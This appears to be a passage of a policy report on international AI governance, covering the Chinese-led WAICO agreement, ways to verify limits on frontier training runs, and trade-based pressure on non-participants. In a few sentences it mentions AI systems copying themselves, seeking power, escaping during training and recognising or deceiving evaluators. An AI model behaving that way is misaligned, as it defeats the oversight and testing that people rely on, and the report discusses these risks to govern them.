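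The agreement provides for only two organs, the Council and a Secretariat. The Council meets in plenary at least once a year and elects its chair with regard to a fair geographical balance. Two-thirds of the members must be present for a decision. They first try to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and if only those 26 attended and all voted, 18 votes would be enough.

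China therefore has no formal veto, which makes WAICO's voting rule more equal than the Security Council's. The rule works less well with very few members. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and two members would then be enough for a meeting. Magliveras warned that one vote could carry a decision. That could happen only if the other member at the meeting abstained, because if both voted, a two-thirds majority would require both votes. The problem would disappear as more signatories ratified, but early decisions on staff and budget rules could shape the organisation for years.

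WAICO's members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which sorts countries into contribution classes. The Council may also consider how developed a country is and what it can afford. Other governments, companies and individuals can give money, and WAICO can earn income from its projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. Without this safeguard, AI companies could fund a body that helps to set standards for their own products. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and settle its contributions.

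In November 2026, China became the first state to ratify the agreement. 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary from China's official Economic Daily, presented this as proof of sincerity and argued that fragmented rules were falling behind the technology. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*. It is unclear whether a third state has ratified. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and mentions no third ratification.

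### Who joined and who stayed out

Stan (2026) noted in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that no country had announced before the signing that it would join. The first 29 names in the table come from Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. Eight more states signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the total was 38.

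| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
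| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

None of these 37 states belongs to the OECD. The United States, the EU countries, the United Kingdom and Japan did not sign. India did not sign either, although the OECD's other four Key Partners did. China is the only country in the table with companies close to the AI frontier, so any safety standard that WAICO agreed for frontier developers would mainly affect Chinese companies.

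Magliveras expects some governments never to join because they already have binding rules, and gives the EU as an example. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the EU signed the Council of Europe's convention despite having the AI Act. A more likely reason is that they distrust an organisation that China designed and will host.

Developing countries have good reasons to join, because membership gives them a vote on standards and China offers practical help. The day after the signing, Xi promised 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries, and cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, Infocom reported. Joining also doesn't force them to choose a side. Kenya and South Africa signed the WAICO agreement in July and were among the first signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call in September.

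### Partner or rival of the UN

Guterres attended the signing, and the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He added that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His attendance does not give WAICO a UN mandate, though supporters can take it and his comments as UN endorsement. The "natural development" remark linked WAICO to China's own programme, not to the UN's.

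What China has agreed to is better evidence for the friendly reading. WAICO's functions include bringing its work closer to the UN's, and the WAICO agreement accepts the purposes of the UN Charter. China also supported the UN's own AI bodies. In September 2025 its deputy foreign minister called the Panel and the Dialogue important platforms for building consensus (Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). WAICO could also pay for training that the UN has promised but cannot yet afford, since Guterres's $3 billion fund still has no named donors.

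Critics see China's proposal as an attempt to gain influence. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, described the vision Xi presented in Shanghai as AI diplomacy to challenge American dominance. The Italian newspaper La Verità headlined its article *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* ("China wants to dictate the rules of artificial intelligence. Europe falls behind"). Magliveras pointed out that one state devised WAICO and has implemented it so far, and argued that newcomers will try to take over a role that a weak UN has failed to fill.

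Several facts support the critics. China's 2023 initiative favoured talks on an institution within the UN, but WAICO is legally independent of it. WAICO's work on training, standards and policy overlaps with at least three of the UN advisory body's recommendations. China hosts the organisation and, as depositary, keeps the official record of who has joined. WAICO's 38 signatories make up a fifth of the UN's members and could arrive at the second Dialogue in New York with a text already agreed in Shanghai.

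They could not impose that text on the UN, because in a General Assembly vote with every member taking part they would need at least 59 other states for a simple majority, and Brazil or Kenya may not always vote with China. Seeking influence is normal diplomacy, and the United States does the same through Pax Silica. WAICO would damage the UN's work if it wrote separate testing standards around Chinese models or shared incident reports only among its members. If it used common UN methods and shared its results, even countries that distrust China could benefit.

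### China's record on catastrophic risk

In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for greater awareness of AI's risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to China Daily's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). In the same passage, he asked countries to oppose placing one state's security above that of others.

It is hard to tell how much he meant by control. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, published by Stanford University's DigiChina, a contributor noted that "controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy but can refer to very different things, including political control and cybersecurity. A chatbot that never criticises the Communist Party is controllable in the political sense, but it could still help someone make a virus.

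Chinese technical guidance is more specific. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, warned that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. It also covered the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Chinese authorities released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, with updated risk categories and recommendations for technical safeguards and governance, according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. Bengio's and Amodei's warnings would therefore not be new to Chinese regulators. But the framework is guidance, so a company that ignores its advice on loss of control does not in itself break the law.

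China's binding rules have concentrated on other dangers. Its 2023 measures on generative AI required companies to assess the security of services that could influence public opinion and register their algorithms before offering them to the public. They also required content to respect "core socialist values". American federal law lacks such controls before release, and Chinese officials could add tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons to theirs. But the measures exempted research and development that companies did not offer to the public, so, like the EU's AI Act, they would not have covered agents that escaped during training.

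In international talks, China has been more willing to accept principles than outside checks. It signed the Bletchley declaration on extreme risks in 2023. A year later Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Fu extended this idea to military uses of AI, saying that humans must always make the final decision. The Center on International Cooperation listed a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents among that month's developments.

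China's support for open-source AI conflicts with its concern about misuse. Open-weight models let a university in Zambia study and adapt an advanced system without depending on a foreign company that might cut off access, but they also let a terrorist group run the same system with its safeguards removed. WAICO will encourage open-source development. In one speech to the Security Council, Fu asked for more of it and also asked governments to stop terrorists from misusing AI. A government can pursue both aims with most models, but it would have to choose between them for the most dangerous ones.

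China was not among the first signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call, but neither were the other four permanent members of the Security Council, so its absence does not prove indifference. China may have seen the call as another project of a small, mostly Western group. It had supported talks on an international AI institution in 2023, but the call adds verification. If China joined, it would have to decide whether foreign experts could examine its models and enter its data centres. It can support the UN's authority in general terms without deciding this, and WAICO does not require it to decide either.

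## Whether anyone could check that the rules are kept

Foreign inspectors in a Chinese or American data centre could count the chips but not see what the chips were doing. To check a rule on frontier AI, they would need to know who is training which model, how capable it is and what safeguards it has. Companies already publish some of this information, for instance under the Hiroshima framework, but nobody verifies it.

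Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study led by the American research organisation RAND, split the job into four tasks. A verifier has to confirm that:

- each declared model came from the training its developer declared
- the model has the properties the rule requires, such as passing a safety test
- known data centres do no undeclared work
- nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rule

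A government that wants to cheat will do it where inspection is weakest. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at known sites but only 30% at hidden ones, the government will build a hidden site, and the inspectors' chance of catching it will be 30%.

### How much hardware a large training run needs

A developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. An American executive order of 2023 temporarily required developers to report models trained with more operations than that (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). The estimate assumes that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and that the developer gets 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, the run takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

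At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, those chips would cost around $900 million. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a power draw of 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s, so they would draw about 29 MW. Such a project needs a large building, a big power connection and many staff, all of which are hard to hide.

Smaller runs leave far less to find:

| Operations in the training run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Approximate power |
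|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 2.9 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.29 MW |

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The draft agreement to halt work towards superintelligence sets the lowest limit. A stricter limit is harder to check because inspectors have to find smaller training runs. One shipping container can hold about 100 H100s, so a developer could fit the 290 chips needed for a run of 10²⁴ operations in three containers.

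### Finding the chips

A verifier with a register of chips would know who is able to train a large model. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators to trace many of the rest, but think roughly a million could remain unaccounted for. That would be enough for more than 30 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations each, though nobody knows how many of these chips are in one place.

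A record of who owns a chip also reveals little about how it is used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, treats a chip's location, user and purpose as separate things to check. Governments could now build a large part of a register from production and sales records, but they would need other methods to learn what owners do with their chips.

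Satellite images can reveal large data centres without anyone's permission. They are reliable for sites above 10 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, because big cooling towers beside a fairly small building look unusual. A site a tenth of that size can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. In the test behind this estimate, a program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Electricity records are also ambiguous, since cryptocurrency mines, like data centres, draw steady power day and night.

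The 10 MW figure comes from a single piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure holds only if the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 29,000 chips in the example fall within that range, so a determined government might be able to hide even a very large run.

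### Seeing what the chips do

Inspectors could visit declared data centres immediately, because counting chips and questioning staff need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for technical tools that are not ready. States have accepted intrusive inspections before. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*).

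Guards at the gate of a data centre would not see a finished model being sent out over a cable. Inspectors inside can confirm that a machine is switched off, but if it is running, they cannot tell by looking whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

A power meter could help check whether a data centre is training AI. During training, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter used to detect this pattern from outside the computers. It detected at least 96% of training when the operator did not try to hide it. Over a full day, it detected most disguised training, and the most effective disguise required about two to four times as much computing for the same result.

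At the setting used for those day-long checks, the meter raised a false alarm in about one in 1,000 recordings of permitted work. A treaty covering 1,000 data centres would produce roughly one false alarm a day, and inspectors would need the right to investigate it. The method has not yet been tested in a real data centre, where other work with a similar rhythm could also trigger false alarms.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used real measurements, though from only one chip and a small model. A monitor first recorded permitted work and then flagged anything that looked different. It caught nearly all the prohibited training, but only when the first recording was complete and honest.

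Power readings are better for identifying the kind of computing work being done than for measuring the amount. Two jobs can draw the same power and do very different amounts of computing, so Kimpson and colleagues concluded that power readings alone set only a loose limit on how much computing could be hidden. The limit is much tighter if the verifier can also rerun some of the declared work and measure how much power it needs.

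A more direct way to check would be to use chips that record which programs they run and protect the record against tampering. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. But the security problems are unsolved, a government may not trust chips from a rival's suppliers, and owners might have to replace many older chips.

A device attached to existing chips would avoid some of that expense. It would copy the data that passes between them, and a separate computer that both sides trust would repeat a sample of the work to see whether the results match. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot of this kind on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo builds such hardware, so it has an interest in presenting it well. Lucid Computing, a start-up, may provide more useful evidence, because a government-funded team at its test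 site tries to defeat the tools and publishes the failures too.

These tools are still experimental. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the means to slow AI down if that became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably require states to shut down data centres. As a similar fallback, the draft superintelligence agreement would require owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

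Switching chips off is a reliable check but a very disruptive one. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and the same data centres often serve them and train new models. Better monitoring would let governments stop the training while keeping the services running.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can report violations that monitoring equipment doesn't detect, such as a secret site or a safety test that managers skipped. Governments could set up confidential channels for these reports now, because they need little technology. Whether anyone would use them depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A company that trains a model on 29,000 chips needs many people, while a military project can choose a few and threaten them with prison if they talk.

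Rewards could make people more likely to report violations. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But as AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know what a project is doing, so whistleblowing will become less reliable.

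Several imperfect methods can detect violations much more reliably together than alone. If chip records, satellites and whistleblowers each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a hidden site, the chance that all three missed it would be 12.5%. In practice the chances are not fully independent, because a government that hides a building well will probably also choose its staff carefully.

### Why limits on training computation weaken

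Any limit on computing weakens as training methods improve. The draft superintelligence agreement cites a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a result that now takes 29,000 chips running for 100 days will take about 9,600 chips next year, just below the number that satellites can reliably detect, and fewer than 1,100 in three years.

Each time states lowered the limit to keep up, they would have to monitor many more organisations. Faster chips add to the problem by fitting the same amount of computing into a smaller building.

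Training runs become harder to locate as developers get better at training over slow connections, because they can use several smaller sites instead of one large one. Baker and colleagues treat all the chips that one organisation controls as a single cluster, wherever they are. This closes the legal loophole of splitting chips between sites, but inspectors still have to find every site.

Developers can also improve a model a great deal after its main training, for example through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the main training and another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is above 10²⁶, but a rule that counted only the main training would miss it. The bill text in *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) deals with this by adding later training to the total.

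Even that rule would not count the computing that a finished model uses to answer a question. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI named extra computing at this stage as one driver of recent progress. A company could therefore stay under a training limit and still get better results by running its model longer on each problem.

A ban on research would be even harder to check. Scher cites a finding that developers used fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could reliably find every group of eight chips in the world. But researchers need more hardware to prove that an idea works at full scale, which gives inspectors another chance to detect the research. Scher lists 28 ways to enforce a research ban, including interviews, search warrants and auditors who work inside laboratories, and notes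 that some are not ready and others may be undesirable.

### Why tests of the models are a harder basis

A rule based on a model's capabilities would avoid most of these problems if tests could measure those capabilities reliably, but they cannot yet. The Panel called evaluation methods underdeveloped and the institutions for independent testing "embryonic". It also warned that models can produce misleading results when they recognise a test. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) adds that scores can be inflated and that test conditions can differ too much from the real world.

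Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. A model that helps a tester plan an attack on a power grid clearly has a dangerous ability. If the model fails to help, it may lack the ability, or the test may have been too weak to reveal it. A treaty that allowed every model whose tests found no dangerous ability would rely on this weaker evidence.

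The verifier must also know that the company handed over the right model. Tests of public products miss models that a company uses only internally. Safeguards can also change after a test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that parts of an audit may become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend automatic monitoring between full reviews.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence in an audit. The lowest describes the best current practice, and at the highest an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say that the top two are not yet feasible. An international body therefore could not yet rely on auditors for certainty about a model.

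Earlier access would help evaluators catch failures during development. Amodei has proposed an independent evaluator who works inside a laboratory while it trains a model, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. China's latest safety guidance lists models deceiving evaluators as a risk, but it gives outside evaluators no legal right to continuing access. Few countries have the experts to fill such a role.

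### How inspectors could protect secrets

Inspectors may see what companies and governments most want to protect. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas an inspector at the missile plant in Votkinsk could not leave with a missile. A data centre that holds the weights may also hold trade secrets, customers' data and military work.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes to keep sensitive data away from human inspectors. Each data centre would contain devices built only for verification, and the two sides would share another data centre that both had checked. This site would analyse the data and release only the result. For example, China could learn that an American training run had stayed below an agreed limit without seeing the code or the model.

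People can apply the same principle with simpler tools. Amodo suggests that the parties agree on a few narrow claims, such as "these chips are not training a model", and withhold everything else. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report only possible breaches, though inspectors would have to make sure it ran every time and nobody could fool it. Brundage and colleagues would let a few auditors see the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors on similar terms, but rival armies are unlikely to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

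Each side would also have to trust the equipment. A monitoring device could be used for spying, and some versions could switch chips off remotely. The draft superintelligence agreement would allow its Council to do this if it could not verify compliance. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study by American, Chinese and European researchers, recommends research that both countries can trust, which could include the design of these devices.

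A respected international body could make inspections easier to accept. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that institutions played an unusually large part in arms control inspections between adversaries. This is a reason to involve the UN or a new agency, even if the United States and China negotiate the rules themselves.

Military AI would remain a problem. The Oxford report predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. A treaty limited to civilian AI would be easier to agree on, but a government could keep inspectors out of a data centre by calling it military.

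### How much checking each framework needs

The need for verification grows with what a state could gain by cheating:

| Framework | What others need to check | What is possible now |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reports | Whether a government or company left out a serious incident | States can start, and victims or whistleblowers will expose some omissions |
| Common safety tests | Whether the tests were sound and the tested model is the one in use | Auditors with good access can check much of this, but cannot rule out deception |
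| Limits on large training runs | Where the chips are and what they are doing | Inspectors can visit known sites, but tools to monitor running chips are still in trials |
| A ban on advanced training and research | All of the above, plus small hidden sites and experiments | Inspectors can confirm that known sites are off, but cannot rule out hidden ones |

Shared reporting of accidents needs little verification because a state that hides one gains no lead in AI, and other states lose only a warning. It can still be slow to set up. American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents in September 2026, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two governments also planned to discuss how to share methods for testing advanced AI, which would not require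 either to open its data centres.

Limits on large training runs are a realistic goal for the next few years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks states could verify rules on AI in data centres within that time if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but they expect that determined states could get around the technical tools until researchers make much more progress.

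A lasting ban needs the most verification, because one undetected cheat could gain a decisive lead while everyone else complied. Governments could prepare for a ban before agreeing to one by tracking every new AI chip now, which would leave fewer unknown chips to find under a later treaty.

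## Whether a framework would help without the United States and China

Most of the chips that inspectors would want to track are in the United States and China. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. The Panel counted 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world, according to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026). UN News (2026) reported that companies from the two countries build almost all the leading general-purpose models.

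### What the other 191 states could reach

If every UN member except the United States and China adopted the same strict rules, those rules would protect nearly 80% of the world's people in their daily use of AI. These governments could decide which models their hospitals, banks and power companies may use, and could make sellers report incidents. They could also regulate their own developers, such as Mistral AI in France, and every data centre on their territory, including those that foreign companies rent.

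Countries in a framework without the United States and China could not stop a training run in California or Hangzhou, or examine a model that an American or Chinese company uses only internally. Many developing countries already depend on AI that they cannot build, inspect or audit, as the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC) notes in *AI explained*. Most military AI would also fall outside the framework, including in other countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that middle powers' general AI rules often exempt defence and national security.

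A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests that, under such a framework, states without frontier developers would gain more from preparing for accidents than from regulating the few large training runs at home. Suppose the risk of a disaster is proportional to computing power, so that 10% of it starts outside the United States and China. Strict rules that halved this part would reduce the total risk by only 5%. If the same countries also prepared well enough to cut the damage from any disaster by a fifth, the expected harm would fall by 24%, though preparation would not help against a disaster that killed everyone.

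### Markets, chip supplies and lawsuits

To lower the risk at its source, outsiders would have to put pressure on American and Chinese developers. Macron's proposal to tie market access to the principles of the Paris Call is one way to do this. Some of those principles apply inside the laboratory, including the promise to be able to shut down a model during training, so the condition could change what a company does in California. A rule that covered only the product on sale would let the company offer Europeans a safer version without changing its practices at home.

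A company will accept such a condition if losing the market would cost it more than complying. Publishing a risk report costs little, so a government could require one even if its market were only medium-sized. Delaying a new model by six months could cause a developer to lose its lead everywhere, and it might prefer to leave Europe for a while. The condition would mainly affect Google, Meta and the Chinese developers, which have not signed the Call.

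The American government would probably treat the condition as a trade barrier, and Trump could respond with tariffs or by withholding American models. The National (2026) reported that in June 2026 he ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, citing national security, and that the company disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. According to Newsday (2026), Anthropic did not think the security concern justified the order, and the dispute increased European distrust of American dominance in AI. Although Trump was not retaliating against foreign rules, the episode showed European governments that they could lose access within days to a model they rely on.

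American companies would also lose money in a dispute like this, so both sides would have a reason to compromise. They might settle on a partial exemption for American companies, as governments did with the minimum corporate tax, but that would remove most of the benefit of a rule about frontier AI.

Control of chip-making supplies looks like a stronger source of leverage. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all have companies that the AI industry cannot easily replace, and their governments could refuse to supply developers who ignore safety rules. So far, this leverage has mostly served the United States. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China. It would find it much harder to use the same leverage against the United States, because the machines contain American parts. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also depend on American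 military support. An embargo would slow the growth of AI but would not stop training on chips already in use.

China's response to American export controls shows what else could go wrong. Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy because China is trying to build its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China can also restrict exports of chip-making minerals such as gallium and germanium, and it threatened countermeasures in November (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

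Countries that host data centres also have some influence, since Chinese companies rent American chips there. But the United States decides who gets those chips. In November 2026 it began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, exempting companies headquartered in the United States (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). A host country that tried to impose its own safety conditions on American companies could find the licences harder to get.

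Lawsuits don't need a foreign government's cooperation at first. If an AI agent from a Californian company shut down hospitals in Canada, a Canadian court could award damages and take them from the company's Canadian property. If that was not enough, the victims would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. American courts often do this for compensation but generally not for fines, and Congress can tell them to refuse, as it did in 2010 for foreign libel judgments that fall short of American free-speech protections. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring foreign developers to hold insurance before they sell anything. This would also give insurers a reason to examine the models, but neither damages nor insurance would cover the worst disasters.

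### Certifying countries and restricting trade

The most detailed plan for putting pressure on outsiders comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their proposed International AI Organization, which would certify countries instead of companies, would work like this:

1. A first group of states sets up the organisation and agrees on minimum safety standards. The group would not need a treaty, as Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, points out.
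2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, it would license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed developer.
3. The organisation checks whether each state has adopted the rules and is able to enforce them. A state without enough experts can ask the organisation to monitor its companies.
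4. Certified states refuse imports if AI from an uncertified country went into the product at any stage.
5. Certified states also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

In a stronger version, a state must write both trade bans into its own law before it can get a certificate. Governments often wait for each other to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because punishment is costly. Here the punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act together to stop it.

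Whether the plan works depends on how much trade the certified countries control. Suppose that following the standards costs a country $3 billion a year and that losing all its foreign trade in products involving AI would cost it $10 billion a year. If certified countries account for 20% of that trade, the country loses $2 billion by staying out, which is less than the cost of following the standards, so it stays out. If they account for 40%, it would lose $4 billion, so it joins.

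Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a group could collapse if members start to leave. With numbers like these, if a member with 15% of the trade leaves a group that has 40%, exclusion from the remaining group costs only $2.5 billion, so other members with the same costs would do better to leave too.

Without the United States, the founders would bear most of the cost at the start. A German carmaker that designed its cars with an American AI model could not sell them in any certified country, including Germany. Customs officers would struggle to tell which AI model had helped design a car. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

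Trager and colleagues take civil aviation rules as a model, and point out that yearly accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that fall. More importantly, the United States helps to enforce the aviation rules by banning airlines from countries that fall short, whereas an AI group founded without the United States would be trying to enforce rules against it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers agree less about AI than about aviation, and they assume that the leading AI states have already begun to regulate.

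Their plan therefore looks better suited to bringing in the last reluctant countries than to starting a framework against the United States and China. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan, that a few major players could be enough to begin. If those players were the EU, Japan, India and Britain, they could start with a narrower ban, such as one on uncertified models in power grids and hospitals. They could enforce it through licences and government contracts, without having to trace the AI behind every imported car.

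International trade law would probably allow such restrictions. Trager and colleagues argue that World Trade Organization agreements let governments restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A common international standard would help show that a ban was not disguised protectionism, but it would not prevent retaliation. The organisation's appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked new judges, so even a country that won its case might gain nothing from the ruling.

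### Ozone, landmines and nuclear tests

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, used trade in much the same way. Members stopped importing the restricted chemicals from countries outside the treaty and later stopped exporting to them. They also banned imports of some products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that followed the limits without joining could avoid the bans, so the aim was to change behaviour rather than to add members. The trade measures and the fund for poorer countries together made staying out unattractive.

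However, the United States was a founding member of the Montreal Protocol. American manufacturers supported the treaty partly because they wanted foreign competitors to follow the same rules, and some were already developing substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals it restricted. The treaty could take effect only when at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals had ratified it. A similar rule for AI, based on computing power, would give the United States a veto, because all other countries together have only 25% of the world's computing power.

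Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others as evidence that treaties involving trade are much more likely to achieve their aims. This is weaker support for their plan than it seems, because governments may be more willing to attach trade penalties to a treaty they already agree on. In that case, their existing agreement explains some of the success.

The 1997 landmine treaty relies on stigma instead of trade. Its members promise never to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but more than 160 countries did, and they have destroyed over 50 million stored mines. The stigma it created also discouraged some non-members from using or selling mines. The treaty could achieve this without the great powers because each mine a country does not lay makes someone safer, whatever other countries do.

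Some AI rules would work the same way. If Brazil bans AI that impersonates doctors, Brazilians benefit even if nobody else follows. But a Brazilian ban on training dangerous models would do little, because Brazilians would still face the danger from models trained in the United States and China.

Non-members can also weaken a treaty, as the landmine treaty shows. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it since December 2025 because they fear Russia, which was never bound by it. Finland is now one of the two countries leading the call for control of frontier AI. A government could leave an AI agreement for the same reason if a hostile neighbour used AI that the agreement prohibited.

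The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 is still not in force, although almost 180 states have ratified it, because its text names 44 states that must all ratify first. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The negotiators wanted to ensure that every country with nuclear technology took part, but the rule also allows any one of the 44 to hold up the treaty for everyone else.

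The treaty has still been useful. Between 1999 and 2025 North Korea was the only country that openly tested nuclear weapons, and the treaty's monitoring stations detected all six of its tests. But inspectors cannot demand to visit a suspected site until the treaty is in force. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by taking effect after a small number of ratifications, as the Council of Europe's convention will. The monitoring would be harder to copy, because distant stations can detect the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion but nothing from a training run.

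### The American and Chinese deal of September 2026

The opposite approach is to begin with the United States and China. If the two governments agreed on a limit for frontier AI, it would cover almost all the leading developers. They have not tried to agree on one yet, but they have begun to talk about accidents.

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Bessent proposed to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, that the two governments tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026) cited a Reuters report that they did not discuss American limits on chip exports.

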